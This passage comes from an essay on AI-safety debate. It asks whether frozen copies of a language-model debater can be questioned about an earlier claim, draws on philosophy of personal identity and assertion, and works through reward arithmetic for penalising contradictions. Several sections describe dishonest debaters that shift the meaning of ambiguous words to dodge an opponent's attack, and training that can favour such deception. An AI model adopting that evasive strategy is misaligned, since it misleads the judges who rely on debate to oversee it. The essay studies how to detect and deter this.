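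A fixed critic stays the same from one debate to the next, but no reward pushes its copies to agree with it. A critic in training is under that pressure, but its weights keep changing and it may find an easier way to win. The organisers could give the proposer and critic separate weights and train only the proposer. Kenton and colleagues note that separate weights would double the memory needed, but would also stop Alice and Bob from interfering with each other's learning.

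### An experiment nobody seems to have run

A limited search found theory and proposals about questioning frozen copies of language-model debaters, but no experimental results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the Google DeepMind document that proposes wiping an opponent's memory, says that initial debate experiments focused on a reading comprehension task. The Hangman branches and the conversations that Dutta and colleagues saved come close to the technique but had no opposing debater, no judge and no reward for winning.

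Existing training software does most of what such an experiment needs. Kenton and colleagues choose a turn at random, keep everything before it fixed, and sample several independent responses from that point. The responses all start from the same weights and context, as those of snapshot copies would. The organisers would only have to replace the next turn with a question about an earlier claim and save the replies.

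A version without training would be cheap to add to Arcadia Alignment's method. For each problem, Arcadia generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, or about 52,500 outputs, for roughly $500. Asking a snapshot copy one question ten times about each solution would add 500 outputs, or about 1%. The researchers could then select the solutions for which the ten answers agree and check whether they are more often correct or only vaguer.

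Testing the defender's reply would require training debaters in at least two runs that differ only in whether contradictions carry a penalty. Researchers would need to track both how often the copies agree with the live debater and how often they are right about what a claim meant. To measure whether the copies are right, researchers could plant a convention in the transcript, such as a statement that ranges include their lower end, and check whether the copies still report it after training.

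## Who is committed when ten copies disagree: weights, context, persona or rule

An experiment with frozen copies would count how often their replies match the live debater's. Before penalising a mismatch, a judge has to decide whether the original claim committed the weights, the context, the character the model was presenting, or whoever the rules name.

In round 2 of the iceberg debate, a debater claims that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. In round 3, the opponent accepts the increase but denies that it would make the water spill. The organisers load the round 2 context into ten snapshot copies and ask each whether "the iceberg's displacement" meant the ice and the air or only the ice. Nine copies answer "only the ice" and one answers "ice and air". The live debater, asked in the same words, answers "ice and air", which protects the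 step the opponent attacked.

This could be chance. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every rate as equally likely, puts the probability that an eleventh copy would also say "ice and air" at

$$\frac{1+1}{10+2} \approx 17\%$$

So even if the later debate had no effect, the live debater would side with the minority about one time in six. Running the live debater ten times would show whether its answer has changed, but not whether the judge may hold it to the answers nine other runs gave.

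### The weights behind every answer

The same weights produced the claim, the ten replies and the live debater's answer. Training changes those weights, so the effect of the reward stays in them even if the organisers delete every transcript after the debate.

It matters who is committed partly because, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs*, punishing the wrong AI won't deter the one that misbehaved. But when all the copies share one set of weights, a penalty in training can't apply to the wrong weights.

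Treating the weights as the committed party commits them to too many claims. They produced both "ice and air" and "only the ice", so they would be committed to both. If the opponent runs on the same weights, they would also be committed to whatever it says.

The philosopher David Chalmers denies that we are talking to the model itself when we use a chatbot. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons. A model is an abstract function that needn't be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. The lack of change makes it awkward to attribute a debater's commitments to its weights, because a debater that makes a claim in round 2 takes on a commitment it didn't have in round 1, while its weights stay the same.

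Someone who thinks the weights are what is committed could narrow that view. Beckmann and Butlin describe a "model-persona" view, on which a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that contribute to its behaviour while a particular persona is active. This might distinguish a debater from the ordinary assistant that runs on the same weights, but it wouldn't distinguish two debaters trained to have the same combative manner. They differ in the answer they have to defend and in what they have said so far, both of which are in the context.

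*Can you be selfish without a self?*, a set of Stanford course notes, reduces the problem to two lines of code that call the same model with the same settings but different contexts. It asks whether these are two agents. In a debate they have to count as two, because otherwise nobody could win.

### A conversation with eleven branches

In Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the thing we talk to is a virtual entity tied to a "conversation-based memory thread". Congdon (2025) quotes his definition of such a thread in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. An instance is a running copy of the model. One instance succeeds another if it receives the other's conversation history as context, and a thread is a series of instances in which each succeeds the one before. An instance in New York can handle one message and an instance in Texas the next, as part of the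 same thread.

Chalmers says a thread has a "quasi-belief" if we can make sense of its behaviour by interpreting the thread as believing something. He doesn't claim that it has beliefs in the full human sense, and he acknowledges that this standard is low, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat meets it.

The thread view suits debate well. It distinguishes two debaters that share weights, and it explains how a commitment can begin in round 2. It also keeps a debater responsible for a claim that it later abandons under pressure, because it made and abandoned the claim in the same conversation.

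The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a shared transcript isn't enough to make different copies the same interlocutor. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post that argues against him, quotes his comparison with a medical practice where patients see a different doctor at every visit. Even if each doctor passes a full transcript to the next, the patient hasn't seen the same doctor twice.

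Beckmann and Butlin reply that a language model carries forward much more than the words. As it processes each token, it stores internal results that it can use when processing later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to the earlier text. Some of the information carried forward resembles a plan. Claude, for example, had the word "rabbit" ready in advance to rhyme with "grab it".

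If another server takes over the conversation with the same weights, it can rebuild these internal results from the transcript, including the plan to end the line with "rabbit". A different model reading the same transcript might end the line with "habit" instead. A snapshot copy rebuilds the debater's internal state from the same weights and transcript, so if that state favoured "only the ice" in round 2, the copies should favour it too.

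But Chalmers's definition doesn't limit an instance to one successor. The round 2 context now has eleven successors, the ten copies and the live debater. Philosophers of personal identity imagine a human version of this case, called fission, in which one person divides into two, each with all the original's memories, plans and character. They can't both be identical to the original, because they would then be identical to each other, and one could be in Paris while the other is in Rome. Picking one of them as the real continuation seems arbitrary. David Lewis proposed that there were two people all along, who shared everything until the split. Applied to the iceberg, this would mean that eleven debaters jointly made the round 2 claim.

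Derek Parfit concluded that what matters in such cases is that memories, intentions and character continue, rather than identity, and they can continue in several people at once. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, summarise his Branch Line case, in which there are copies of me who aren't me, yet I have as much reason to care about their future as about my own.

His argument is about concern for one's own future, and commitments may work differently. Suppose a woman borrows £100 and then divides into two people. It would be odd if dividing cancelled the debt, so presumably both successors owe something. If one successor borrows another £50 the next day, the other doesn't owe it. By the same reasoning, all eleven branches inherit the round 2 claim, but a copy's explanation comes after the split and commits only that copy.

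On the thread view, the copies' answers can still be evidence of what the claim meant. The copies share the live debater's past up to the claim, and nine out of ten give the same account of it, though the live debater hasn't given that account itself. Wiped copies provide weaker evidence because they haven't received that history, so they aren't successors at all under Chalmers's definition.

The organisers could try to rejoin the branches by inserting the question and a copy's answer into the live debater's context, as though the debater had given that answer in round 2. The live debater would probably then take the answer into account, but the same method would work with a forged one. If inserting text is enough to commit a debater, the commitment comes from the organisers' decision to insert it.

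### A character for each continuation

Congdon has a different objection to treating the thread as the speaker. A model told to act as a villain may immediately reverse its apparent beliefs, and he asks whether the user is still talking to the same thing. Perhaps the speaker is the character, and a thread can contain several characters.

Shanahan and colleagues' account of role play, in which a regenerated reply can name a different object in twenty questions, supports the same conclusion. On the strictest version of this view, every continuation has its own speaker. Nine characters meant only the ice, one meant the ice and the air, and the live debater is a twelfth character if we count the one that made the claim. This explains the split without assuming a hidden choice or a lie, because each character has spoken only once and none has contradicted itself.

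It also excuses too much. The live debater's answer in round 3 was sampled as well, so it would come from a new speaker with no duty to defend the round 2 claim. A critic that calls a solution correct and then attacks it would count as two speakers, neither of which had contradicted itself. Congdon's own suggestion divides the conversation even more finely, into units too short to cross-examine. He thinks that if threads exist at all, they exist token by token, each one produced by the weights and the text before it.

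The forum post on Birch describes someone who writes a list of things to do, with a probability for each, such as 50% for eating a pizza and 10% for a walk. A random draw picks the walk, and the person goes. The person who takes the walk is still the one who wrote the list, although chance chose the walk. Similarly, if the debater's probabilities in round 2 allowed for both readings, the draw that picks one of them doesn't create a new speaker.

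Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" more broadly, to mean a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant, that can be recognised across contexts. On their "instance-persona" view, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one such profile is active. They also distinguish personas from shallower roles, such as an assistant playing Voldemort while still refusing harmful requests. A model that has taken on the character more deeply doesn't refuse them.

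In a small experiment on how a persona persists, researchers used a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B, an open model, to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They left the text unchanged but edited the internal results stored for the model's own earlier turns, moving them about 15% towards the assistant persona. When asked ten times who it was, the edited version called itself a language model every time, while the unedited version always called itself a ghost. The researchers describe the result as preliminary. If it holds more widely, a snapshot copy inherits the debater's persona along with its context, and a wiped copy may lose that persona.

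On this broader account, though, the persona view does little to settle the iceberg example. A debater that takes "displacement" to mean one volume rather than another hasn't changed its character. All the copies would share one persona with the live debater, so they would again be a single speaker with many branches.

The view would be more relevant if the debater's character had changed between rounds, but it isn't obvious that a change of character should cancel old commitments. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his head. People said he was "no longer Gage", but the case is usually understood as one man who changed, and he would presumably still have owed any debts from before the accident.

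### Liability without a single speaker

An employer may have to pay for an accident that its delivery driver causes on the job, even though the two are not the same person. Likewise, the organisers could make the live debater answer for its copies without deciding whether they are all the same debater.

Legal writers have proposed something similar for AI agents. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each AI action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. They want the law to apply some duties and penalties directly to AI systems, for practical reasons that don't depend on whether the systems are conscious. Waltermann, in the journal *Technology and Regulation*, calls it a misconception that AI systems can't be legally responsible because they aren't "real agents".

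Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company that humans own and AI systems run. Each of its actions would have to carry a digital certificate, and the law would not treat an action without one as the company's. In a debate, the software's label on a copy's reply could serve as the certificate.

The obvious objection is that a rule can hold anyone to anything. It could hold the debater to the tenth copy's answer, or to a coin toss. The comparison with an employer is also weak, because employers choose their drivers, give them instructions and can dismiss them. The live debater does none of this, and its opponent decides which claim to ask about, how to word the question and, under the 2020 rule, which reply the judge sees.

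But the debater controls the wording of its claim and any notes it leaves in the context, so it is reasonable to hold the debater to a copy's explanation of that wording. The law of agency suggests a limit, since a principal generally isn't bound by what an agent does beyond its real or apparent authority. The organisers could give a copy authority to explain phrases in an existing claim but not to make new claims, whereas under the 2020 rule it can do both.

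A rule still needs reasons, and some of them will be facts about the copies. A rule that binds debaters to the answers of snapshot copies is easier to defend than one that binds them to coin tosses, because the copies' answers tend to be informative about the claim. Defenders of the rule have to show that judges decide better with it than without it, but they don't have to show that the copy and the live debater are one speaker.

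### If a language model asserts nothing

We have assumed so far that somebody asserted the iceberg claim in round 2. Philosophers have tried to define assertion by the norms that govern it, the beliefs that cause it, its effects on listeners or the commitments that come with it. Cappelen and Dever consider how such theories would apply to AI. If assertion depends on belief, the debater asserted the claim only if it can believe things. If assertion depends on commitment, there must be somebody who can be held to the claim, and whether there is remains in dispute.

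Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They conclude that a language model with only its initial training doesn't meet the first. One that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but other agents still can't sanction it. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds that neither side's arguments are easy to dismiss.

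Training by debate might make one of these requirements easier to meet and another harder. During training, losing a debate by the judge's decision changes the debater's weights, which looks more like a sanction than anything a chatbot's user can do, though losing no longer changes the weights once training stops. But the debater is rewarded for persuading the judge, so it is less clear that its statements have the function of describing anything.

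Perhaps the statements belong to a human. Butlin and Viebahn discuss AI systems that produce "proxy assertions" on behalf of people, as a spokesperson might. This doesn't suit debate, because the same organisers usually run both sides and would be asserting both that the water spills over and that it doesn't. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxy assertion can't fill the responsibility gap for chatbots in general. He thinks the chatbot itself seems responsible, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

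Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe and connects it with the study of scientific instruments. A judge could use either idea. In a game of make-believe, the players can agree that a copy's reply counts as the debater's, just as children can agree that a tree stump is a bear. If the debater is an instrument, the ten replies are ten readings, and it is useful to know that nine agree and one doesn't, even if an instrument can't commit itself to anything.

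If language models assert nothing, the organisers can still measure how well copies predict the live debater and make the copies' replies binding under the rules of the game. It is harder to use the copies to interpret the debater's claims, because there may be no speaker whose meaning they could report. The judge could instead ask which reading makes the debater's argument work, but no single reading does this for "the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over".

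### Four verdicts on the same ten replies

| Whom the claim commits | PREDICT: did the copies foresee the live debater's answer? | INTERPRET: what did "displacement" mean? | BIND: may the judge hold the debater to "only the ice"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | mostly not, though chance could explain it | usually "only the ice", but the weights support both | yes, but to "ice and air" as well |
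| The thread | mostly not; the later debate may have changed the answer | probably "only the ice", on the word of nine good witnesses | no, the copies spoke after the split |
| The sampled persona | mostly not; the copies are other speakers | perhaps nothing until somebody asked | no |
| Whoever the rules name | mostly not, and the rule doesn't require it | whatever the rules define as the meaning, if they define one | yes, if the rules say so |

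The verdicts on prediction barely differ across the four views, because a theory about who is speaking doesn't change the count. Further runs of the live debater could change those verdicts for all four views.

On interpretation, the thread view makes the best use of the nine replies, but it depends on the copies being good at explaining the claim. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It tested 12 models on sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining", which are odd because the speaker seems to take back what they have just said. The models largely recognised this oddness. They followed a norm of assertion as speakers but didn't use it as listeners, and their reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule rather than thinking about the speaker. A copy explaining an earlier claim is in a similar position to a listener, so it may report what "displacement"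 usually means without working out what this debater meant by it. The study didn't test ambiguous claims, and larger commercial models may do better.

The question can also make the meaning look more definite than it was. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses Kevin Newsom, an American judge who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of words such as "landscaping". It points out that this approach assumes that there is one correct answer and that a model can supply it. The iceberg question offers only two readings, so a 9–1 majority may partly reflect which options were offered. The organisers could add "the claim doesn't settle this" as a third option, but the copies could use it to evade the question, as they could with "it depends".

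Only a rule gives the judge a usable way to decide which of the copies' answers bind the debater. If commitment depends on the weights, the debater is bound by everything its copies say, and if it depends on the sampled persona, the debater is bound by almost nothing. If it depends on the context, the debater is bound by its own claim but not by a copy's explanation of that claim. Anyone who wants cross-examination to lead to a penalty therefore has to defend the rule on its merits, starting with how it treats a debater that has told the truth.

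### An honest debater with the same ten replies

Suppose an honest debater claimed in round 2 that the iceberg's displacement stays the same when the air escapes, so the water level doesn't change. This is correct if "displacement" covers the air. The debater derived the claim from the principle that a floating object displaces its own weight in water, and never considered whether the term covered the air.

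When asked to choose, nine copies say "only the ice" and one says "ice and air". The claim is false under the majority's reading, because the ice below the waterline increases. The live debater now says "ice and air", as it did in the dishonest case, and the judge sees the same ten replies in both cases. A rule that makes the majority's answer final would penalise the honest and the dishonest debater equally.

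This is harsh on the honest debater, which wrote an imprecise sentence but made no mistake about the water. A fairer rule would treat the majority's answer as binding unless the live debater can show otherwise. The debater could point to something it wrote before the challenge, such as a note in round 1 that defined displacement. It could also adopt "ice and air" throughout, as with the repair to the primes argument. That would save the honest debater but not the dishonest one.

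When people use debate to answer a question, an unfair penalty can make them accept the wrong answer. A judge who penalised the honest debater might wrongly conclude that the water level changes. So the people relying on the verdict have a reason to want a fair rule, whether or not the debater has interests of its own or is owed a fair hearing.

In training, what matters is how the rule treats honest and dishonest debaters on average. Suppose an honest strategy wins a share $h$ of its debates and a dishonest one wins a share $w$. The rule penalises the honest strategy in a share $f$ of debates and the dishonest one in a share $d$, and each penalty costs $\lambda$. Honesty earns the higher average reward when

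$$\lambda(d - f) > w - h$$

For example, suppose the dishonest strategy wins 60% of the time, the honest one wins 50%, and the penalty is 0.25. If the rule penalises 60% of dishonest debaters and 10% of honest ones, honesty scores 0.475 on average and dishonesty 0.45. Training then favours honesty, although one honest debater in ten is wrongly penalised. If the rule instead penalises 40% of honest debaters, honesty scores only 0.40, and training favours dishonesty again.

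A training signal can therefore be useful even if it is sometimes unfair, as long as the rule catches dishonest debaters often enough to compensate. If the rule penalised honest and dishonest debaters equally often, it would add noise without encouraging honesty. This could happen with the two iceberg debaters, because a rule based only on the ten replies can't distinguish them.

The organisers also have to decide which piece of text the penalty falls on. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a penalty of $\lambda$ for writing text $y$ in context $c$ changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

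$$-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ in that context. The change makes $y$ less likely the next time the model is in a similar situation. Every copy shares the weights, but the copies' replies, the live debater's answer and the original claim are different texts in different contexts, and penalising each would teach the model something different.

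If training penalizes the nine copies that said "only the ice", future copies will tend to change their answer to "ice and air", which is what the live debater needed. If it penalizes the live debater's answer, the model learns to stick to what its copies say. That restrains a dishonest debater but also teaches an honest one to abandon a correct reading.

Penalising the round 2 claim seems more promising. The model would learn to avoid wording that its copies and its later self explain differently. It might write "the total volume below the waterline" instead of "the iceberg's displacement", which is only a few characters longer. The honest debater's claim would still be true, and the dishonest debater would have to commit to a reading under which one of its steps fails. The model might still settle on vaguer wording that its copies always explain in the same unhelpful way, but the penalty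 would at least apply to the only text the debater wrote before anyone asked what it meant.
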